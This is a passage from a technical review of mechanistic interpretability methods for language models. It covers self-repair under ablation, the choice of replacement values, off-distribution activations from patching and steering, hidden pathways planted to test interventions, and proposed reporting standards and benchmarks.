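The older result may still be correct given how it was measured. Wang and colleagues selected heads whose direct effect exceeded a threshold after the knockout, so they could have included heads that already wrote the name before it. They also used mean ablation and measured direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used paired prompts and measured total effects. The two measures could differ if a head writes more of the correct name after the knockout but later components cancel the increase. Rushing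 and Nanda add that some backup heads copy names in the intact model on more varied text, so "backup" may describe their role in IOI sentences better than their role in general.

### Ablating more heads can do less damage

Group interactions also affect whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the 118 heads outside it, and then all 144:

| Ablated heads | Fall in the logit difference |
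|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups acted independently, ablating both would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The actual drop is smaller than the drop from ablating the circuit alone, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The group interaction is −2.52.

While the circuit is intact, the heads outside it favour the correct name, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they favour the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the difference by 1.08. If the intact difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating only the circuit leaves a preference of about 1.2 for the wrong name, whereas ablating every head leaves almost no preference between Mary and John. The outside heads still carry information from the original sentence,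 in which "John" occurs twice, and some of them may favour a repeated name.

Here the remaining heads add to the damage, which is the reverse of self-repair. A researcher who ablated only the circuit might conclude that its heads contribute 4.75 to the logit difference, but more than 1 of that comes from what the other heads do when the circuit is ablated.

### Whether the replacement value changes the repair

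Zeroing a component could trigger compensation that resampling doesn't. Chan and colleagues imagine a module that takes over only when another module is at zero, which would have this effect. Rescaling is a more ordinary way it could happen, because a zeroed component adds no length to the residual stream, while a mean or resampled value still adds some.

Rushing and Nanda compared resample, mean and zero ablation for self-repair through normalisation. They took one head in Pythia-160M and the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and counted how often ablating it reduced the normalisation factor and so enlarged the remaining logits. This happened on 90.66% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct contribution to that logit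 was positive. No attention head or MLP block in that model comes after this head, so only the normalisation could have caused the rise.

Zeroing a head doesn't always rescale the residual stream more than the other two ablations do. In GPT-2 small, it did for one head, but for another all three rescaled the stream by similar amounts. The comparison covers only the final normalisation, so it doesn't show whether zeroing makes later heads and neurons compensate more than resampling does.

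The straight-line relationship of Ahmad and colleagues suggests how those might differ. Return to the invented head that writes 11 on Mary prompts and 9 on John prompts. In the replacement formula, let r be the value from the opposite prompt, so that a strength of 1 is a full swap:

| Replacement value | Strength on a Mary prompt | Strength on a John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (10) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
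| Opposite prompt (9 or 11) | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 5.5 | −4.5 |

On a Mary prompt, zeroing moves the head's output 5.5 times as far as a full swap. On a John prompt, zeroing moves it in the opposite direction, so the signal for "John" becomes stronger than normal. A later component that opposes this signal would oppose it less on the Mary prompt and more on the John prompt. Averaging over both kinds of prompt could then make a strong response look weak. These intervention strengths are far outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues found a linear relationship, so the real responses would probably be smaller than a linear extrapolation implies.

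Mean ablation is milder on average but uneven. On the IOI prompts, it put L9H9 outside the range between its two natural values for 8% of prompt pairs, and L9H6 for 40%. Resampling from a balanced set of prompts causes either almost no change or almost a full swap, depending on the sampled prompt's answer. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of repair for the same head, even if the later components follow the same rule in both.

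In Ahmad and colleagues' own swaps, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the later neurons they checked, far less than its share in Rushing and Nanda's survey. They point out that a swap replaces one signal with another and need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. But the two percentages measure different things in different models, so the contrast is only a hint, not a controlled comparison of replacement values.

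### Why a negative push gets past the repair

Compensation is one reason that setting a feature to zero may change too little. Suppose a feature directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and later components restore 70% of any change to it. Multiplying the feature by M then lowers the difference by

2 × (1 − M) × 0.3

Removing the feature lowers the difference by 0.6, setting M = −1 lowers it by 1.2, and setting M = −5 lowers it by 3.6. If the intact difference is 3, only M = −5 changes the answer. Repair still restores 70% of what that intervention removes, but the remaining 30% is more than 3.

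The repair may also have a limit. If later components can restore at most 1.4, setting M to −1 removes 4 and leaves a fall of 2.6. Ahmad and colleagues found that most responses levelled off once they pushed the main neurons past a full swap. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's correction began to weaken when they amplified the previous layer's output beyond twice its normal strength. They suggest that steering may need such large amplification to exceed this correction. They amplified whole layers, so their result only indirectly supports the same explanation for negative multipliers on single features.

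A successful push still doesn't show how much the intact model relies on the feature. A second feature might add only 0.6 to the logit difference, with no later components compensating for it. Removing this feature lowers the logit difference by 0.6, M = −1 lowers it by 1.2 and M = −5 by 3.6, the same amounts as for the feature above. The first feature writes more than three times as much as the second, but sweeping M can't distinguish them from the output alone. Measuring their direct effects, 2 and 0.6, would.

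### Direct effects, group ablation and freezing

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in its measured effect rarely makes an important component look unimportant. The error is more likely to mislead when a component is borderline or when a claim depends on the exact size of an effect.

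Measuring direct effects avoids the repair because later components can't respond to the change. But a direct effect includes only what a component writes straight to the output. This measure misses the heads that detect repeated names, and it includes in full any output that a later neuron erases. McGrath and colleagues found that early attention layers in the Chinchilla model had almost no direct effect, but ablating them caused large losses.

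Group ablation removes a component together with whatever might replace it. Choosing the group is difficult because even 26 heads form about 67 million subsets. Gong and colleagues prove that no score for a single component, computed only from its activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method ablates a known set of heads, such as the name movers, and measures how much each other head's effect grows. Scoring every candidate takes only about two extra runs per head.

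This method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on disrupting the model.

That success seems to conflict with the finding that three of the eight backups don't become more important without the name movers. Gong and colleagues zeroed heads and measured changes across all tokens, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used ABC prompts and measured the difference between two names. A head may become more important for the overall prediction without becoming more important for choosing Mary over John. The method also requires knowing the main components in advance, and intervening on larger groups puts the model in a less natural state.

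A third remedy is to freeze later components at the outputs they had in the intact model during the ablation. Gong and colleagues used this to check that the heads they had found perform the repair. When they removed the name movers and froze those heads, the logit difference dropped sharply. Freezing every later component except the normalisation separates the repair from rescaling, and freezing the normalisation as well leaves only the direct effect.

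But freezing can overstate a component's contribution. In the erasure example, the first component adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.7, so their net contribution is 0.3. If a researcher removes the component but freezes the neuron, the neuron still subtracts 0.7, although the signal it was offsetting is gone. The logit falls by 1, which is the correct size of the component's direct effect but more than three times the 0.3 it would fall if the neuron were free to respond.

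## When interventions create activations the model never produces

Interventions can create off-distribution activations, meaning ones unlike any that the model produces on natural inputs. This happens when a researcher removes a signal but freezes the neuron that normally cancels part of it. Mean ablation can also do this, as can the negative multiples and large steering coefficients that researchers often need to change an answer.

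An intervention provides weaker evidence about how a model normally works when it creates activations the model never produces. Training shapes a network's response only to the activations that occur during training, so an activation outside that range might switch on a later neuron that stays at zero on every natural input. If that neuron changes the output as the researcher predicted, they could wrongly conclude that the model normally computes its output from the activation they changed.

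### Mixing two natural activations

An activation can be off-distribution even if every number in it comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural activation lies at (r, 0), on the right edge, and another at (0, r), on the top edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second coordinate from the other produces (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

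√(r² + r²) = √2 · r

which is about 41% beyond the edge of the circle.

If the natural activations covered the circle evenly and the researcher paired them at random, only about one patch in ten would land outside it. But some will land outside if the researcher runs enough patches, and the same is true of nearly any other shape. By swapping coordinates among enough natural activations, a researcher can build every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. The only convex shapes that contain all these combinations are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In a real network, neurons that respond to related things rise and fall together, so their values don't fill a box.

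Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations.
- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with its reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a subspace of several directions, where swapping values between two prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. They tested a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap.

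Grant and colleagues measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move, on average, to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between intervened and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They point out that this shows divergence is common but doesn't show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

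### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. Suppose two numbers in an activation, a and b, rise and fall together, so that natural inputs produce (1, 1) or (3, 3) but never (3, 1) or (1, 3). A later layer uses the exact value of a but only the sign of b. Replacing the b in (3, 3) with the b from (1, 1) creates (3, 1), but the output stays the same because b is still positive.

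Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. If an intermediate layer responds to the size of b before a later layer discards it, the swap could still mislead a researcher studying the intermediate layer.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it can undermine the claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway. They illustrate this with a small network that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

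unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network adds up the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is above zero. There are two natural activations in each class. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this vector to the class B activations:

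| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

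The patch moves both B activations into class A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), however, the whole total comes from unit 3, which is zero on every natural input, so the patch's success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest blend of natural A activations, the effect disappeared, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But that blend, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the exact average of the two natural A activations, and its total is also zero, so the network would not assign it to class A. An activation moved to a blend of natural ones therefore may not behave like a natural one, and mean ablation has the same weakness.

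A divergent activation can also produce the right output on the tested prompts and the wrong output on others. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context signal and a third class, C. When the signal is weak, the patched activation gives A, as intended. Once the signal passes 0.75, the patched activation gives C, although natural activations give C only when the signal is above 1. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

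### Directions that seem to carry a signal

Searching for a direction by gradient descent makes hidden pathways more likely to matter, because the search keeps any direction that produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a direction can arise. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

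h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero on every input, so h₂ is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. If the researcher instead patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the output is also 5. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch changes h₁ and h₂ equally, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to hold x because the difference between the runs came from the disconnected h₁ and reached the output through the dormant h₂.

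Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. The model has to keep track of whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, and earlier work had found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in the block's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream, then patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names:

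| What the patch replaces | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP block's whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

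A fall above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, and a negative fall means the patch strengthens the right answer. A single direction in the MLP block appears to carry the name order, but patching the whole block, which includes that direction, has no such effect. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part of it that the block's output weights ignore. The residual-stream direction has neither problem.

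Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components passing a signal through the residual stream. The block's neurons respond to the signal, and its output weights can write to almost any direction in the stream, so such a direction can exist even if the block plays no part in the task. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as one that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position must pass through, and checking any direction by other means.

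### The reply

The stronger results in the residual stream don't settle whether the MLP direction is an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, test h₃, the value that actually carries the signal in the toy network, by removing its disconnected part. The output stays the same when h₃ rises by 2 and h₂ falls by 1, so h₃ also has a disconnected part. Without that part, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 moves the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects h₃ even though it is the correct answer.

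In their view, this is ordinary geometry. Natural activations vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and a good description of how a network represents something may include some of that variation. They also consider the evidence from real models weak:

- The MLP direction flips only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything.
- The logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% while the answer stays the same.
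- Each direction in the factual experiments came from a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any others.

The objection to the test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. The 4.2% is less decisive. Makelov and colleagues argue that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so shifting half the logit difference from one place is a large effect even if few answers change. The reply also doesn't explain why patching the whole block fails or why random weights work as well. These results suggest that the direction can control the model's choice of name, but the intact model probably doesn't use that block to track the order of the names.

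### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which interventions succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP block a few layers after the intervention, u is a direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all the test prompts, and the model answers them as before. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit switches on and can push the model towards one answer.

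Each altered model had 24 units of this kind. Liu and Chen could rerun any intervention with these units switched off to see whether its success depended on them. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the expected answer only when the units are on.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions included patches of whole activations, mean differences multiplied by up to 5, and swaps along directions found by DAS, some at up to four times the normal size.

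They then tested whether various measures could separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range over models and tasks:

| How the pathway affects the model | Distance from natural activations | Clamping later neurons | Projecting, then clamping |
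|---|---|---|---|
| New units write to the output | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| It drives one existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| It drives 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| It drives 128 neurons, each within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance here is between the altered activation and a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 for every model and pathway, so successes that worked through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Simple distance to the nearest natural activation did about as badly. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

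The toy network of Makelov and colleagues has the same property. Its natural activations all have the form (x, 0, x). The genuine patch to (1, 0, 5) is 2.83 from the nearest of these, while the misleading patch to (3, 2, 1) is 2.45 away. Yet the genuine patch differs from (5, 0, 5), the natural activation for x = 5, only in h₁, which does not affect the output.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen propose looking at the neurons after the intervention instead. Their test has four steps:

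1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer the model prefers, and by what margin in logits.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron to stay within its recorded range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the one before.
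4. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

The score, which they call the hidden-pathway contribution, is

score = max(0, margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

Suppose the model's answer typically leads the alternative by 4 logits. After an intervention, "she" leads "he" by 3, but with the later neurons clamped, "he" leads by 2. Clamping lowers the margin for "she" by 5 logits, from 3 to −2, and dividing by the typical margin of 4 gives a score of 1.25. A score above 1 means that unusual activity contributed more than a typical margin. Divergence that doesn't affect the later layers scores zero, however large it is.

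The test scored at least 0.82 on the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of range. Those scores are partly by design, since clamping reverses that kind of change. When the pathway consisted of new units, which are always zero on natural inputs, clamping was nearly the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check.

Pathways that keep every neuron in range are harder to detect, because each neuron takes a value it often has anyway and only the combination is unnatural. Clamping neurons one at a time therefore changes little, and the test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that can detect unusual combinations first moves each layer's activation onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This raised scores to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and for subject–verb agreement in Qwen,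 but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

In the same experiment, optimisation often favoured the hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three more visible kinds of pathway, the planted units supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. On subject–verb agreement, where the models have a stronger signal of their own, the share ranged from almost none to 76%. High accuracy from a learned swap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the learned direction.

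### What unmodified models show

Tests with planted pathways show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the IOI task for all of them except Pythia 1.4B. The standard interventions were whole patches, mean differences, and DAS swaps with and without an added random direction. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of each type scored above 1, and in Qwen2.5-7B none did.

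The exception came from restricted DAS, which must find a direction that avoids both the one DAS would normally choose and the directions along which activations vary most. In Pythia 6.9B, with only one of these high-variance directions excluded, none of restricted DAS's 2,232 successes scored above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, on subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1, as did 47 of 155 when four high-variance directions were excluded. All the successes that scored above 1 were at the final token in layer 20. They involved neurons that are active on natural inputs but that the intervention pushed out of range, not neurons that are normally silent.

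Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because there is no planted answer to check them against. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which would distort the score. Restricted DAS is unusual in that it is designed to look for success in the wrong place, so the figure of about 30% doesn't apply to ordinary patching.

The low rates for standard interventions offer only limited reassurance, because the test can't detect every kind of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. If natural hidden pathways are mostly of the second kind, a rate of 0.8% or even zero would be weak evidence against them.

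The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention. In the two largest models, it covered only every second layer. Liu and Chen also did not set sparse features to negative values, so their result offers little reassurance about an M of −5.

### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

One remedy is to penalise divergence from natural activations while training the intervention. Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

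On a synthetic task, they trained DAS with a version of the penalty as its only objective. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training. They caution that smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

Since distance at the intervention itself is a poor guide, Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the later layers, though they tried this only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the more visible pathways, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A penalty can steer the search towards the model's own mechanism only if the search space includes that mechanism, so it didn't fix restricted DAS. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded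 less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted units.

Another approach repairs the activation after the intervention. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic examples, on one billion residual-stream activations. To correct a steered activation, they blend it with an equal amount of random noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation towards natural ones while keeping much of the intended change.

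The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of points, can measure how realistic generated activations are. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, activations generated from pure noise scored 0.53 against real ones, while sparse autoencoder reconstructions of real activations scored 1.99. Two sets of real activations differ by 0.22 through sampling alone. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the generated activations had a smaller advantage, scoring 5.93 against 6.91 for the reconstructions.

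Correcting steered activations in this way improved the trade-off between the strength of a concept and the fluency of the text for 500 sparse autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment. In the sentiment test, the correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

Fluent text is a good goal for steering, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer through its usual computation. A researcher who adds α·v and then uses a diffusion model to remove noise has tested α·v plus whatever the diffusion model changed, so the effect can't be attributed to v alone. The diffusion model also processes each token separately and isn't given the original activation without noise, so it can lose information about the prompt or produce an activation that is natural in general but wrong for that text.

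The path of an intervention can matter as well as its endpoint. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers form a loop, with the days in order. When they moved an activation from Tuesday to Friday along a curve fitted through this loop, the model's probability shifted smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

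*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast in steering a model towards a chosen probability distribution. Straight-line steering moved the predictions away from the target. Steering along a curve requires knowing the concept's values and having natural examples of each. This is feasible for weekdays and ages but harder for a concept such as honesty.

### Whether a smaller intervention is safer

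Small interventions limit the interaction between a component and the rest of the model, and they are less likely to push neurons to values they never normally reach. In Liu and Chen's altered models, even DAS directions learned from the unmodified versions could activate the planted pathways when the swaps were scaled up. With the more visible pathways, this activation accounted for 31% to 63% of successes on the pronoun task in the three larger models.

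A smaller intervention doesn't always produce a more natural activation. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, fully swapping one day for another on the opposite side (λ = 1) produces a natural activation on the circle. A half swap (λ = 0.5) lands at the centre, a distance of 1 from every natural activation. In another counterexample, Makelov and colleagues found that patching a single MLP direction gave a misleading result, but patching all 3,072 neurons did not.

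The length of a change also predicts its effect poorly. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between the length of a random change to an MLP block's output and its effect on the model's loss, with some small changes doing a lot of damage and some large ones doing little. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding that setting a feature to zero affects performance much more than doubling it, although both move the stream the same distance, in opposite directions.

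The same paper describes a disagreement about whether sparse autoencoder errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim compared the errors with more realistic vectors and found nothing pathological about them. How harmful a change appears therefore depends on which other changes of the same size a researcher compares it with.

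Small interventions can also miss real effects. According to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the output typically stays almost the same while an intervention is small, then shifts roughly in proportion to the intervention as it grows. This initial plateau may be error correction, in which later layers absorb small disturbances. Part of it could also come from measuring the output change with KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small shift in the logits and so looks flat at first even if the logits respond immediately.

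*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation towards different directions while keeping its length constant, to separate the effect of direction from that of length. The model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A small step may therefore have no effect because later layers corrected it, rather than because the model doesn't use that direction.

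## What a study should report so that its interventions can be compared

When an intervention has no effect, readers need to know at least how large it was to interpret the result. Researchers have proposed several lists of what an interpretability paper should report, and one benchmark prescribes the replacement value.

### The six-part description

Miller and colleagues describe any ablation test of a circuit by six choices. The table shows how they classify the IOI study by Wang and colleagues, as evaluated, and the search algorithm ACDC:

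| Choice | Options | IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | Whole components, connections, or complete paths from input to output | Whole components | Connections |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | All |
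| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising | Noising |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside | Everything outside |

The result that would support a circuit depends on whether the study noises or denoises, and whether it does so inside or outside the circuit. Noising the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and denoising it should restore the behaviour. Noising everything outside the circuit should leave the behaviour intact, and denoising everything outside it should not restore the behaviour. Denoising whole components is a less strict test than ablating every connection outside the circuit, because clean information can still travel along connections that the circuit doesn't include.

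Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. They prescribe very little about the procedure itself. If a circuit consists of connections, researchers should ablate connections, and if it specifies token positions, the test should be specific to those positions. They leave the choice of replacement value to the researcher.

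Two studies can make the same six choices and still run different experiments. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes how this happened with zero ablation in GPT-2 small. The heads in a layer compute separate outputs, which a matrix then mixes into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Huang audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of this mixed vector, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

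Huang compared this version with a corrected one on a task where the model repeats a sequence of four words. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Both versions would count as zero ablation of single heads, so a study also needs to report where in the computation the change happens.

### Guidance from 2024

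Much of the practical advice on patching dates from 2024 or just before. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by replacing words instead of adding noise, and measuring the logit difference instead of a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda give similar advice and distinguish two uses of patching.

In exploratory patching, a researcher changes one component at a time to find candidates. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts that differ in one narrow respect to identify what each component tracks. In confirmatory patching, the researcher changes many components together to test a proposed circuit, which requires prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. An effect size from the exploratory stage is therefore a reason to test a component, and a paper should report which stage each number comes from.

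They also suggest calculating several output measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. Accuracy can suit a final test but is a poor guide during exploration. In Huang's results, for example, GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of arithmetic questions right and 99.5% of the copying questions. Accuracy could not fall any further on arithmetic, and on copying a head could lower the model's confidence without changing any answers. The log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks.

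This guidance concerns patching between prompts, so it doesn't help a researcher choose a multiplier or a steering coefficient.

### Checklists since 2025

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a checklist of seven items. Four cover what the study measures, what type of evidence the method provides, what type the claim requires, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. The other three cover alternative explanations, robustness checks, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. The checklist mentions zero, mean and resample ablation only as an example of what to vary in the robustness checks, along with prompt templates and random seeds, so a study could complete that item by changing only the seed.

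A separate proposal comes from Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want conferences to require five things of authors:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it.
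5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. The proposal doesn't specify which replacement value to use or require a second value.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section of this kind in any. In eight, the researchers wholly or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little because its coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, where a section of the main text wouldn't appear.

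### A benchmark with a fixed replacement value

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) fixes the intervention instead of asking researchers to describe it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark for a competition and explain its rules in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The benchmark scores a circuit by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual prompt, which this report has called a corrupted input. Each test prompt has one fixed counterfactual. The rules also fix the tasks, the four models, the output measure and nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model.

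Shared rules allow comparison across papers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) could compare new scores for Llama 3.1 with the original benchmark results without rerunning the older methods. Few groups have competed under these rules, though. Three teams entered circuits in the 2025 task, and one entered its other track.

MIB scores still can't go straight into a table with older faithfulness percentages, because the benchmark uses a different formula:

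faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit, and −4 for the model with everything ablated, because the counterfactual answer now has the higher logit. The MIB formula gives 7/8, or 88%. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, as Miller and colleagues do for IOI, gives 75%.

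The benchmark fixes the value used to test a circuit but not the value used to find it. Arad and colleagues list results for edge attribution patching, a fast estimate of each connection's effect, with three replacement values. On the first three rows, 0 is the best score. On the last, higher is better:

| Test | Found with means | Found with optimal constants | Found with counterfactual prompts |
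|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Models with known circuits | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

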